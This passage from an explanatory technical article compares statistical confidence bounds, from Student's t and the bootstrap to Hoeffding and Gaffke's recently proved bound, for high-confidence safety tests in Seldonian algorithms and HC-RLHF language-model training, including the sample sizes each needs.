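Student's t puts the same margin above the mean as below it, however skewed the scores are. BCa can put more on one side, so the direction of the skew decides which test is stricter. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues preferred BCa because they found Student's t "overly conservative" on their data. Those data were importance-weighted returns, which have a long upper tail, and the t margin tends to be too wide for a lower bound on such data. For an upper bound on harm scores with a long upper tail, the t margin is too narrow. The 2015 finding therefore doesn't carry over to a typical harm constraint, where Student's t would pass unsafe systems too often.

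BCa is still an approximate bound, and resampling cannot produce a harmful answer that the sample doesn't contain. It also takes more computation than Student's t. Two thousand resamples take little time for a single safety test, but candidate selection predicts the result of the test for every model it considers, and each prediction needs its own resamples. Thomas and colleagues found the BCa version demanding enough that they limited how often they ran it in their digital marketing experiment. Student's t needs only a mean and a standard deviation, and it gives a smooth formula that a training procedure can optimise directly. This is probably part of why later work mostly uses it.

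### HC-RLHF: Student's t in language-model training

The most prominent recent use is HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues for high-confidence reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and label separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. From these comparisons, a reward model learns to score helpfulness and a cost model learns to score harm. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to get high reward while keeping its average cost under a threshold τ.

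The safety test uses the cost model to score the trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then applies Student's t to these costs with δ = 0.1.

With 4,000 held-out prompts the margin is tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations of the cost. The cushion during training is much larger. Training holds the average cost plus K standard deviations under τ, where

K = 4·t(1 − δ, B − 1)/√B + 2·t(1 − δ, n − 1)/√n

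B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the size of the safety data. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. Even with 128 answers in a batch, the most their hardware handled in one step, K is about 0.5. A model that meets this condition has roughly 25 times the margin it needs for the test.

The HC-RLHF experiments trained three small open models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B) and compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of cost constraint but no cushion and no test. A GPT-4-class model judged answers to 100 new prompts. For LLaMA3.2-3B, it found the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29. These comparisons measure model quality, which depends on the training, and don't test the bound.

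Two other experiments test safety more directly. In the first, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 training examples resampled from their data. Every candidate passed the test, and every one was safe on a large held-out set. If the true rate of unsafe results were 10 percent, 30 safe runs would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the result suggests a rate below δ. But this record is due to the training cushion rather than the test, because no unsafe candidate reached the test and a test that passed everything would have done equally well.

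In the second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues made the threshold stricter in steps, from 0 down to −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF produced a safe model every time. Safe RLHF produced safe models at 0, −4 and −7 and unsafe ones at −9 and −12. They acknowledge that a single run per threshold can't establish a failure rate.

The paper only partly meets the duty to state its assumptions. Its theorem lists the normality assumption, but the abstract mentions the proof without this condition, and the discussion of the second experiment describes the safety guarantees as holding regardless of the threshold or the size of the data set. That claim is too strong for a test based on Student's t, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the size of the data set.

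The Hoeffding alternative in an appendix needs bounded costs, but a cost model trained on comparisons can output any number. A user would have to clip the costs first, which changes what the constraint measures.

Apart from that obstacle, the drawback of a guaranteed bound would be modest here. If the clipped costs spanned ten standard deviations, Hoeffding's margin with 4,000 prompts would be about 0.17 standard deviations. That is eight times the t margin but only a third of the cushion that training already aims for, so a candidate that meets its training condition would pass either test. The usual argument for approximate bounds, that a guaranteed test would return no candidate, seems weak for a team that can cheaply generate and score thousands of answers.

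### What the software offers

The standard materials teach the subject with Student's t. The UMass Amherst tutorial has readers build a quasi-Seldonian algorithm because such algorithms tend to be more practical and need less data. Its helper code, shown in *Coding Environment Setup*, includes a function for the t bound. The wording on the next page is less careful. It states that with the safety test in place the algorithm "will be Seldonian", although that test uses Student's t.

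The Seldonian Toolkit follows the same practice. Its first worked example, in *Tutorial C*, fits a line to made-up data and requires the mean squared error to lie between 1.25 and 2.0. A note warns that using Student's t makes the algorithms "technically quasi-Seldonian", and a later tutorial on fair lending carries the same note. Hoeffding's bound could not replace Student's t in the first example even if the software offered it, because the data contain normal noise, so the squared error has no maximum.

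The Seldonian Toolkit doesn't appear to offer Hoeffding's bound. Its *Coming soon* page still lists the bound as the top priority for a release in spring 2023, on the grounds that it will allow "true Seldonian algorithms". The toolkit's *Changelog* records the addition of weighted importance sampling, another feature from that list, and support for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but it mentions neither Hoeffding's bound nor the bootstrap. Student's t is the only method named in the documentation of *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode*, the class that computes the bounds.

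One component of the package, *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode*, does use a different bound. According to its documentation, it bounds the average of the worst 10 percent of squared errors with theorems that Thomas and Miller published in 2019. For an ordinary average, users who want a different bound have to write their own component, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*. Hoeffding's formula takes one line of code, but supplying the range is harder, because the existing function takes the data, the sample size and δ, and has no named input for the smallest and largest possible values.

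Approximate bounds are also standard in some software outside the Seldonian literature. Hopes, a library for choosing between policies using recorded data, can rank them by the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval. According to Hopes' *Selection*, the library computes the interval with the bootstrap by default and offers Student's t as the other method.

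## The case for tighter guaranteed bounds

Defenders of guaranteed and approximate bounds have mostly agreed that a guarantee requires a lot of data. The third position is that most of this data was needed only because of the formulas people happened to use. Thomas and colleagues found Hoeffding's guaranteed bound impractical, and in the running example even the empirical Bernstein margin is four times as wide as the Student's t margin.

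Newer bounds use every score instead of only the mean and standard deviation. One of these, Gaffke's bound, comes within about 0.003 of Student's t in the running example and holds for every distribution on the known range.

### Anderson: bounding the whole distribution

In 1969 the statistician T. W. Anderson published a bound that starts from the cumulative distribution function. This is the curve that gives, for each score x, the share of answers scoring x or less. The sample has such a curve and so does the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve is nowhere more than β below the sample's curve, where

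β = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved an inequality of this form in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the sharp constant for δ up to 0.5 in 1990.

Anderson's bound is the largest mean of any distribution that meets this condition. Moving the lowest-scoring share β of the sample to the top of the range gives this mean. With 500 answers and δ = 0.05, β is 0.055, or about 27 answers, so Anderson's bound is roughly the sample mean after changing the 27 lowest scores to 1.

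β is also exactly Hoeffding's margin for scores between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound is what this procedure would give if those 27 scores had all been 0 to begin with. If they were higher, moving them to 1 adds less, so Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5.

Harm scores tend to cluster at 0. If at least 28 of the 500 answers score exactly 0, Anderson's bound is the same as Hoeffding's, 0.115. Even if none do, the 27 lowest scores can't average more than the overall mean of 0.06, so the bound is at least 0.111 and the candidate fails. Anderson's method helps an upper bound when the scores lie near the top of the range and, by symmetry, a lower bound when they lie near the bottom. It is therefore more useful for the 2015 kind of test, which puts a lower bound on returns that are mostly small, than for an upper bound on harm.

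### Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller: simulating the positions

The next step came in 2021, when My Phan, Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. Their method uses the position of each observed score, meaning the true share of all possible answers that score no higher than that score.

If a user knew the positions, finding the largest possible mean would be easy. Sort the scores as z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, with positions u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. A share u₂ − u₁ of all answers scores above z₁ but no higher than z₂, so count all of them as z₂. Do the same for every gap, and count the share above the highest observed score as 1. With z₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 1, u₀ = 0 and u₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 1, this gives

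m(z, u) = Σ zᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to n + 1

The true mean can't be higher than m.

The positions are unknown, but for every continuous distribution they vary from sample to sample exactly like n sorted uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Ties, which occur with discrete scores, can only raise the positions, and higher positions make m smaller. Anderson's method in effect uses one floor for all the positions together, uᵢ ≥ i/n − β. Simulation uses their full joint distribution by drawing many sets of random positions, computing m for each, and taking the 95th percentile of the results.

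The simulated positions are independent of the observed scores, but the true positions are not, because a sample with unusually low scores is one whose positions are unusually low. It therefore isn't obvious that the 95 percent guarantee still holds. To address this, Phan and her co-authors fix a rule for ranking all possible samples before seeing the data. For each simulated set of positions, they take the largest m over every sample that the rule ranks no higher than the observed one, and then take the 95th percentile of these maxima. They proved that this gives a guaranteed bound for any ranking rule. If the rule ranks samples by Anderson's bound, the result is never looser than Anderson's, and in their simulations it was much tighter for many distributions.

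The drawback is computation, since each simulated set of positions requires a search over possible samples.

### Betting against a mean

Another group of methods treats each possible mean as a claim that a gambler can bet against. Suppose someone claims that a model's true average harm is m or more. Before each score X appears, the gambler can buy tickets that cost one dollar and pay

(1 − X) / (1 − m) dollars

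Each one-dollar ticket pays back more than a dollar if the harm score is low and less if it is high. If the claim that mean harm is at least m is true, a ticket pays back at most a dollar on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Markov's inequality, a gambler who starts with one dollar then has at most a 5 percent chance of finishing with 20 dollars or more. The test rejects the claim if the gambler finishes with at least 20 dollars. The upper confidence bound is the largest m for which the test does not reject the claim.

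A safety test needs only one of these games, the one where m equals the limit. In the running example, a ticket pays (1 − X)/0.9, or about 1.04 dollars on average. If the scores are about as skewed as in the bootstrap example, a gambler who stakes half their money on every answer has more than 20,000 dollars after 500 answers, so the candidate passes easily.

The stake is hard to choose. A small stake earns little even when the claim is false, but a gambler who stakes everything loses it all on a single answer with a score of 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, whose 2024 paper made the approach popular, set each stake from the scores seen so far. STaR-Bets, a 2025 method by Vorácek and Orabona, recalculates the stake at every step from the money the gambler still needs and the number of scores left. Awkwardly, the result depends on the order of the scores, so two teams with the same 500 scores in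 a different order can get different bounds.

Optimised betting uses the single stake that would have been best in hindsight, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the scores. A real gambler can't use this stake because it depends on scores that haven't appeared yet, and the argument from Markov's inequality fails for the same reason. Surprisingly, the test is still valid. Zhu and Duchi (2026) proved this in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, where they call the method the nonparametric likelihood ratio, and another group proved it independently at about the same time.

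Zhu and Duchi also found that, on large samples, optimised betting has a margin of about √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors. At δ = 0.05 this is 2.45, compared with 1.645 for a normal approximation. Hoeffding's margin is also about 2.45 standard errors when the scores have the largest possible spread. So betting removes the part of Hoeffding's excess over the normal margin that comes from assuming the worst variance, but keeps the part that comes from Markov's inequality. If a model's true average harm is two standard errors below the limit, a large-sample test passes it about 64 percent of the time with the normal margin and about 33 percent with optimised betting.

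### Gaffke's bound

Norbert Gaffke proposed the remaining bound in 2005. For scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Add one extra score to the sample, equal to the top of the range. With 500 answers there are now 501 scores, and the new one is 1.

2. Draw 501 random weights that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. This is the uniform Dirichlet distribution. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) has a simple recipe: draw 500 random numbers between 0 and 1, sort them, and use the gaps between neighbours (including the gaps to 0 and to 1) as the weights.

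3. Compute the average of the 501 scores with these weights.

4. Repeat many times, sort the averages, and take the one at the 1 − δ position.

In symbols, with D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ for the weights,

U = the 1 − δ quantile of D₀ + D₁X₁ + … + DₙXₙ

Gaffke's method resembles the bootstrap. A bootstrap resample gives each observed score a weight of 0, 1/500, 2/500 and so on, depending on how often it is drawn. Gaffke's weights vary continuously, and the extra score stands in for harmful answers that the sample missed, which a bootstrap resample can't include.

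A sample with no harm at all shows what the extra score does. Suppose that 100 answers all score 0. The weighted average is then just D₀, the weight on the added 1. That weight exceeds t with probability (1 − t)¹⁰⁰, and setting this equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/100) ≈ 0.030

Student's t and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of 0 here, because the sample has no spread. Hoeffding's bound is 0.122.

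No guaranteed bound can be lower than 0.030 on this sample unless it uses extra randomness. For example, a bound of 0.025 would fail too often for a model that scores 1 on 2.7 percent of its answers and 0 on the rest. This model has a true mean of 0.027 and produces 100 harmless answers in a row 6.5 percent of the time. The bound would be below the true mean in all of those samples, which is more often than δ allows. The same argument works for any number below 0.0295.

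For the 500 scores in the running example, Gaffke's bound is about 0.070. Gaffke's method adds a single score of 1, while Anderson's changes 27 of the scores to 1. The added score raises the average by only 0.002, and the randomness of the weights accounts for the other 0.008 of the margin.

| Bound | 500 scores, mean 0.06, standard deviation 0.10 | 100 scores, all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.115 | 0.122 |
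| Anderson | 0.111 to 0.115 | 0.122 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Optimised betting | about 0.072 | 0.030 |
| Gaffke | about 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 0.067 | 0 |

The two figures marked "about" shift slightly with the skew of the scores. With the same spread, a candidate can pass Gaffke's test with a sample mean of up to about 0.09, nearly as high as with Student's t. A team that switched from Student's t to Gaffke's bound would need to train only slightly more cautiously.

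In the student-grades experiment, the strongest case for Student's t, a test using Gaffke's method would have behaved almost exactly like the one using Student's t, and it would have had a guarantee. The wide range that made Hoeffding's bound so loose there would hardly affect Gaffke's method, which would add one value of 8 to about 17,300 pairs and so raise the average by less than 0.0005.

When scores can only be 0 or 1, Gaffke's bound is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound for proportions, published in 1934. So a team with a yes-or-no safety measurement can use the Clopper–Pearson bound.

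### A proof after 21 years

In 2005 Gaffke conjectured that the bound holds for every sample size, but he proved it only for two measurements and checked it numerically up to 15. In 2019 Learned-Miller and Thomas arrived at the same bound by a different method, using the simulated positions described above without the search over other samples that Phan's team later added. The bounds are the same because the gaps between sorted random positions are the Dirichlet weights, so m(z, u) and Gaffke's weighted average have the same distribution. Learned-Miller and Thomas could also only conjecture that the bound was valid in general.

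Before anyone proved Gaffke's bound valid, an algorithm that used it in the safety test was not strictly Seldonian. The test's error rate seemed to stay below δ wherever anyone checked, but nobody could guarantee that it always would. Phan and her co-authors got around this by taking the largest m over many samples instead of the m for the observed sample alone. This made a proof possible, but it can only make the bound looser.

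Vlassis and Thomas settled the conjecture in July 2026, in an eight-page paper. Their theorem concerns the same ticket payoffs as the betting game, xᵢ = (1 − Xᵢ)/(1 − m). For a claimed mean m, let

K = Pr( x₁D₁ + … + xₙDₙ ≤ 1 )

where only the weights are random. K is a p-value, a number that small values of which count against the claim, and the test rejects the claim when K is at most δ. The theorem is that if the payoffs are independent, never negative, and average at most 1, then K is at most δ with probability at most δ, for every δ and every sample size. A little algebra shows that K is also the share of Gaffke's weighted averages that reach m or more. Rejecting every m that fewer than 5 percent of the averages reach therefore leaves the 95 percent position as the bound.

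With one measurement, the theorem is Markov's inequality. With more than one, an important step in the proof goes back to Gaffke. Any payoff distribution with mean 1 is a mixture of two-valued distributions that also have mean 1, each with one value below 1 and one above, plus possibly some payoffs of exactly 1. Drawing a payoff is therefore the same as drawing a pair of values at random and then drawing one of the two. If the error rate is at most δ for every possible choice of pairs, it is at most δ for the mixture. So the proof only has to cover two-valued measurements, though the pair can differ from one measurement to the next.

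Vlassis and Thomas's theorem is new, but there is little reason to doubt it. Fu, Han and colleagues (2026) used it in *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* to prove a large part of Uriel Feige's 2004 conjecture about sums of random variables. They also wrote a proof of the conjecture's best-known case, including the theorem, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

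### How tight the bound is

Within two weeks of the proof, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) compared the bound with its competitors in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*. They confirmed, as Gaffke already knew, that K is never larger than the p-value from optimised betting on any data set. A smaller p-value rejects more of the claimed means, so whenever the measurements are independent, Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as the one from optimised betting, and therefore at least as tight as the one from any strategy that stakes a fixed fraction throughout. The result doesn't cover strategies that change the stake along the way, such as STaR-Bets, so the evidence for those comes from simulations.

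Anderson's bound is never tighter than Gaffke's either. In at least 95 percent of simulated draws, all the random positions stay above Anderson's floor, and the weighted average is then at most Anderson's bound. The 95th percentile of the weighted averages, which is Gaffke's bound, is therefore at most Anderson's bound too.

On large samples, Gaffke's bound approaches the normal bound. Ming and colleagues proved that, for independent measurements from one distribution, its margin at δ = 0.05 shrinks to 1.645 sample standard errors plus a remainder that becomes negligible by comparison. In the limit the guarantee adds no width, which is the strongest single argument for the third position. Both older guaranteed bounds stay wider than the normal margin by a constant factor, however large the sample.

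Approaching the normal margin isn't enough to make a bound useful, though. An interval that Austern and Mackey published in 2022 has the same limit and was already a guaranteed bound. In the simulations of Ming and colleagues, it was between 1.2 and 4.4 times as wide as Gaffke's on average, with samples of 25 to 1,000. For 100 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two-sided 95 percent intervals had widths of 0.25 and 0.12. (They approximated the 2022 interval on a coarse grid and warn that this overstates its disadvantage somewhat.)

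They also compared Gaffke's interval with the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, STaR-Bets, optimised betting and a related method on five distributions. Gaffke's interval was the shortest in every comparison, but each comparison averaged only five simulated data sets, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

*Exact, narrow and fast* compares intervals for small samples without simulation error. It considers scores that can take only the values 0, ½ and 1, and computes coverage by going through every possible outcome for 3,321 different distributions. With 30 measurements, the lowest coverage of Gaffke's 95 percent interval was 95.4 percent. Hoeffding's never fell below 99.1 percent, which suggests it is much wider than necessary. On average, Gaffke's interval was 17 percent shorter than the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and 37 percent shorter than Anderson's.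 It was only 7 percent wider than the Student's t interval, which fell short of its nominal coverage.

Gaffke's test is still somewhat conservative. Ming and colleagues ran it on samples of 30 from seven skewed distributions whose true mean was exactly at the limit. It erred between 1.6 and 2.8 percent of the time, whereas an ideal test with δ = 0.05 would err 5 percent of the time.

A bound better than Gaffke's exists, but only in a narrow sense. The word "inadmissible" in the title of Ming and colleagues' paper means that another valid rule never gives a larger p-value than Gaffke's and sometimes gives a smaller one. For two measurements with payoffs of 0.5 and 2, Gaffke's p-value is 0.667 and the improved rule's is 0.618. For three or more measurements, the known improvement applies only when all but one or two of the scores exactly equal the mean being tested, which will practically never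 happen with 500 harm scores. Ming and colleagues say that their result doesn't yet give a generally useful tighter interval.

They also describe a rule that multiplies the p-value by a random number between 0 and 1 whenever every payoff is at least 1, as with 100 harmless answers. The rule is valid and stricter on unsafe claims, but the same data could pass on one run and fail on another, which few teams would want from a safety test.

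Every bound ranks samples by how harmful they look. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) proved in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that no valid bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's can improve on it. A tighter valid bound would have to rank at least two samples differently.

Zhu and Duchi built another p-value that extends the Clopper–Pearson test, and it also matches the normal test on large samples. It requires slightly less than independence, only that the same limit on each measurement's average holds whatever values the others take. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (August 2026) describes Gaffke's interval as the "previous empirical state of the art" and proposes a new betting interval. So the claim that Gaffke's interval is the shortest applies only to methods that existed in July 2026.

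### What the bound still needs

Gaffke's bound removes the assumption that the sample mean is normal. It keeps several others.

The proof of Gaffke's bound requires independent measurements. Betting tests still work if earlier scores affect the spread of the next one but not its average. Gaffke's bound has no guarantee in that case, as *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* points out. Hoeffding's derivation and Student's t also assume independence, so the requirement is no disadvantage for a test on randomly chosen prompts.

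**A common mean.** Vlassis and Thomas don't need the measurements to come from the same distribution, but their theorem tests a claim about all the measurements at once. If the test rejects the claim that every mean is at least 0.10, it follows only that at least one mean is below 0.10. Bissias and Learned-Miller make the matching point for lower bounds, where the guarantee covers the largest mean. For an upper bound on harm, the guarantee covers the smallest mean.

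Suppose a team tests 250 prompts about cooking and 250 about weapons, with the numbers fixed in advance. The two groups probably have very different average harm, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bound lies above the overall average. The team can fix this by drawing all 500 prompts at random from a single mixture of the two topics, which gives every measurement the same mean. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require this change, because it also holds when the means differ.

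Gaffke's bound requires a known range because the score it adds is the top of the range. A wide range also loosens the bound. If harm scores could go up to 100 and the observed scores stayed the same, the added score alone would raise the average in the running example by 0.2, and no candidate could pass a limit of 0.10. This penalty is inversely proportional to the sample size n, as it is for empirical Bernstein, but it is smaller. When all the scores are 0, Gaffke's bound is about 3/n times the range, compared with 8.6/n times the range for empirical Bernstein. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) extends the method to data without a known range, but only under extra conditions on the distribution.

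The guarantee holds only for a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. Retesting a candidate after adding 200 answers gives an unsafe candidate a second chance to pass. Some betting tests allow retesting as answers are added, because the gambler can keep playing and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars when the claim is true stays at 5 percent.

But Zhu and Duchi proved that, for any test that allows unlimited looks, the chance of passing a model whose true mean stays a fixed number of standard errors below the limit falls to about δ as the sample grows. A team that will run a single test on a set amount of data gains nothing from the extra looks, so Gaffke's bound is the better choice. A team that expects to collect more data later has reason to prefer betting.

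Gaffke's bound takes more computation because it has no simple formula. Random draws approximate it, but the actual error rate may then differ slightly from δ. With 20,000 draws, the position of the estimated 95th percentile is uncertain by about 0.15 percentage points, so the strict guarantee requires either a small allowance for this or an exact calculation. The textbook formula for the exact calculation breaks down numerically when scores are nearly equal. Ming and colleagues avoid this with a spline method. For scores with a limited set of values, *Exact, narrow and fast* describes an algorithm that takes less than a millisecond at any sample size and comes with Python and R packages.

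A millisecond is negligible for the safety test, which computes one bound for one candidate. Candidate selection is harder, for the same reasons as with the bootstrap, but it can use a faster approximation without affecting the guarantee. Student's t, applied to the sample with an extra 1 appended, gives 0.070 in the running example, the same as Gaffke's bound to three decimals. A poor approximation would cause more rejections, but the false-pass rate would stay below δ.

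### Does any safety test use it yet?

Possibly no safety test uses this bound yet. Its proof dates from July 2026, and the tests in the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorials and in HC-RLHF use Student's t. That could change, since Philip Thomas co-wrote the original Seldonian papers, the HC-RLHF paper, the 2019 conjecture and the 2026 proof.

HC-RLHF would first need a cap on its cost scores, as it would to use Hoeffding's bound. For tests on scores that already have a range, the toolkit's function for the bound would need only the new formula and one more input, the largest value that a measurement can take.

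## How much data each bound needs

The candidate in the running example had a sample mean of 0.06, well below the limit of 0.10. Suppose its sample mean were 0.08 instead, with the same standard deviation of 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The test passes once the margin is no larger than the gap between the sample mean and the limit, now d = 0.02. Solving each margin formula for n gives the number of scored answers needed to pass.

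For Hoeffding's bound, with a range of w,

w√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ d becomes n ≥ w² ln(1/δ) / (2d²)

With w = 1 this is 2.996/0.0008, or 3,745 answers.

For Student's t, the condition t·s/√n ≤ d becomes n ≥ (t·s/d)², which is 25t² here. The large-sample multiplier of 1.645 gives n = 68, but at that size the multiplier is about 1.667, which raises the required n to 70.

Empirical Bernstein takes more work, because its two terms shrink at different rates. Write L for ln(2/δ), which is 3.689, and x for 1/√n. If n − 1 is treated as n, the condition is a quadratic in x:

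(7wL/3)·x² + s√(2L)·x − d = 0

The positive root is about 0.0349, so n is about 819, and the exact formula gives 820. At that sample size, the variance term accounts for 0.0095 of the gap and the range term for 0.0105.

With a stricter limit of 0.01 and a sample in which every score is 0, the gap is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0. Hoeffding's bound needs 2.996/0.0002, or 14,979, scores. Only the range term of empirical Bernstein remains, so n − 1 must be at least 7L/(3 × 0.01), which makes n 862. Gaffke's bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is at most 0.01 when 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so it needs 299 scores.

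| Bound | Limit 0.10, mean 0.08, s = 0.10 | Limit 0.10, mean 0.09, s = 0.10 | Limit 0.01, all scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3,745 | 14,979 | 14,979 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 820 | 2,109 | 862 |
| Gaffke | about 190 | about 500 | 299 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 70 | 273 | 2 |

Gaffke's figures in the first two columns are approximate because they depend slightly on the skew of the scores. In the last column, Student's t passes after two harmless answers only because two identical scores have no spread.

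### What drives the numbers

Hoeffding's count is the same in the last two columns because the gap is 0.01 in both. It is four times the count in the first column, where the gap is 0.02. Halving the gap also roughly quadruples the count for Student's t. The counts for empirical Bernstein and Gaffke's bound grow by a factor of only about 2.6, because part of their margin shrinks like 1/n. That part is negligible in very large samples, where halving the gap quadruples their counts too.

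Halving the standard deviation cuts the Student's t count to about a quarter and leaves Hoeffding's unchanged.

The range has the opposite pattern. If the scoring scale went up to 10 while the observed scores stayed the same, Student's t would still need 70 answers in the first column. Hoeffding would need about 374,000, a hundred times as many as before, while empirical Bernstein would need about 5,300 and Gaffke's bound about 1,500.

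The ratio of the sample sizes given by the Hoeffding formula and the large-sample t formula does not depend on the gap between the candidate and the limit. At δ = 0.05 the ratio is about 0.55·(w/s)², where w is the range and s is the standard deviation. In the example the range is ten standard deviations wide, so Hoeffding needs roughly 55 times as much data as the t bound.

A stricter δ increases the required sample size by a larger percentage for Student's t than for Hoeffding. This matters for tests that check several candidates on the same data. The diabetes algorithm that Thomas and colleagues described in 2017 takes a short list of l policies fixed in advance and tests each one on all of its data at δ/l. With ten policies, an overall δ of 0.05 becomes 0.005 for each test, which raises the required sample size by 77 percent for Hoeffding and about 145 percent for Student's t.

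The table assumes a sample mean of exactly 0.08. If 0.08 is the true mean, the sample mean lands above it about half the time, and the candidate fails. For a 90 percent chance of passing, the test needs about 4,570 answers with Hoeffding, 1,090 with empirical Bernstein, 340 with Gaffke and 215 with Student's t. Hoeffding then needs about 21 times as many answers as Student's t, down from more than 50 times, because every bound needs the same allowance for an unlucky sample, and that allowance makes up most of what Student's t needs.

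### Rare harms

Every guaranteed bound that adds no randomness of its own needs at least 299 answers, for the same reason that 0.030 was the lowest possible bound after 100 harmless answers.

This minimum sample size applies only when the sample contains no harmful answers. If each answer is either harmful or harmless, Gaffke's bound is identical to Clopper–Pearson. It then needs 473 answers to pass a limit of 1 percent if one of them is harmful, and 628 if two are.

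The limit of 0.00052 in *Understanding Understanding* is much stricter. When the sample contains no failures, the paper's Chernoff bound equals Gaffke's, and the system first passes at about 5,760 answers. With three failures in 10,000 answers, the bound is 0.00094 and the system does not pass. The paper's rule of thumb is 1,000 questions for an average score and 10,000 for the rate of rare failures.

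These differences matter most when people do the scoring. In 2024 the same paper estimated the cost of human judgement at $5 to $50 per item. At $10 each, the 299 answers in the table would cost about $3,000 to score, and Hoeffding's 14,979 would cost about $150,000. A team pays again each time it retrains the model and needs fresh safety data.

### The 2017 regression experiment

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from the artificial job applicants in the 2017 paper. Each applicant has an aptitude and a résumé score, which is the aptitude plus random noise. Aptitudes average 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Ordinary regression finds the most accurate line, which predicts that an applicant's aptitude is two-thirds of their résumé score. This line underrates the stronger group and overrates the weaker one, so their average errors differ by 0.67. Thomas and colleagues allowed a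 difference of only 0.1, with δ = 0.05.

The Hoeffding version needed around 500,000 data points to return a model more than half the time. The Student's t version needed around 1,500, less than 1/300 as many, and also kept its error rate below δ.

Most of this ratio follows from the formula above. A line that treats both groups equally predicts an aptitude equal to the résumé score, so its errors are just the noise, with a standard deviation of 1. The test uses paired differences, as in the student-grades experiment, which have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Four-fifths of the data go to the safety test, so 500,000 points make about 200,000 pairs. With δ/2 for each direction, Hoeffding's margin on 200,000 pairs is 0.1 if the range of a paired difference is about 33. That range is more than 23 standard deviations, and Hoeffding's bound needs so much data because the amount required grows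 with the square of this number.

A range of 33 is wider than it needs to be for most of the data. Aptitudes and résumé scores in this problem mostly lie between −3 and 3, which would put the paired differences between −12 and 12. But even with a range of 24, no model could pass the test using Hoeffding's bound with fewer than about 266,000 points. The noise is also normally distributed, so no finite range is strictly correct, and the Hoeffding version relied on a slightly false assumption too.

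The experiment compared the loosest guaranteed bound with an approximate one and left out everything in between. The same arithmetic fills in the rest. With a range of 33, a perfectly fair line whose sample gap happens to be zero could first pass at these sizes:

| Bound | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 500,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 17,000 |
| Gaffke | about 3,000 |
| Student's t (approximate) | about 1,900 |

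(The Student's t figure is somewhat above the reported 1,500, which the paper gives only as a rough number.)

Empirical Bernstein was already available in 2017 and would have needed about a thirtieth of the data that Hoeffding's bound needs. Hoeffding's bound needs over 250 times as much data as Student's t, and Gaffke's bound needs about 1.5 times as much. As with the student grades, the experiment is stronger evidence against Hoeffding's bound than against guarantees in general. These comparisons use minimum sample sizes, and a real run would need more data with any of the bounds, because candidate selection doesn't always find a fair line and the sample gap is rarely zero.

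### The 2015 policy-improvement experiments

Two years earlier, Thomas and colleagues had measured a much smaller gap, because their guaranteed bound was a variant of empirical Bernstein rather than Hoeffding's. This variant reduces every value above a ceiling c to c, and c then replaces the range in the bound. Reducing values can't raise their average, so a lower bound on performance stays valid. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c.

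They compared this bound with Student's t and the BCa bootstrap on three problems:

- In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a program has to drive an underpowered car up a hill by first reversing up the opposite slope.
- The gridworld is a 4 × 4 board on which the program looks for a short path from one corner to the other.
- The digital marketing problem uses real data from a Fortune 20 company to choose which advertisements to show to visitors.

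One complete attempt at the task, called a trajectory, counts as one data point.

On Mountain Car, using the algorithm that processes a fixed data set once, the guaranteed version never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories but improved it safely with 900. BCa needed the least data, and Student's t needed an amount in between. With 5,000 trajectories, the choice of bound no longer mattered because all three versions moved directly to an optimal policy.

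With few trajectories, candidate selection tended to pick policies that looked excellent on the training data but failed the test. Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, to decide how far a candidate could move from the original policy. This reduced the guaranteed version's requirement from 900 trajectories to 400 without changing the bound.

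The paper reports that BCa could support improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. This figure isn't comparable to the 900 because it comes from a different algorithm, which collects data in batches and tests a new candidate after each batch. On Mountain Car the batches contained 50 trajectories, so 50 was the smallest number the experiment could have produced. This algorithm also reuses old test data in later tests, so the test set grows, but the guarantee weakens after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the guaranteed bound to be conservative enough to far outweigh the error from reusing the data.

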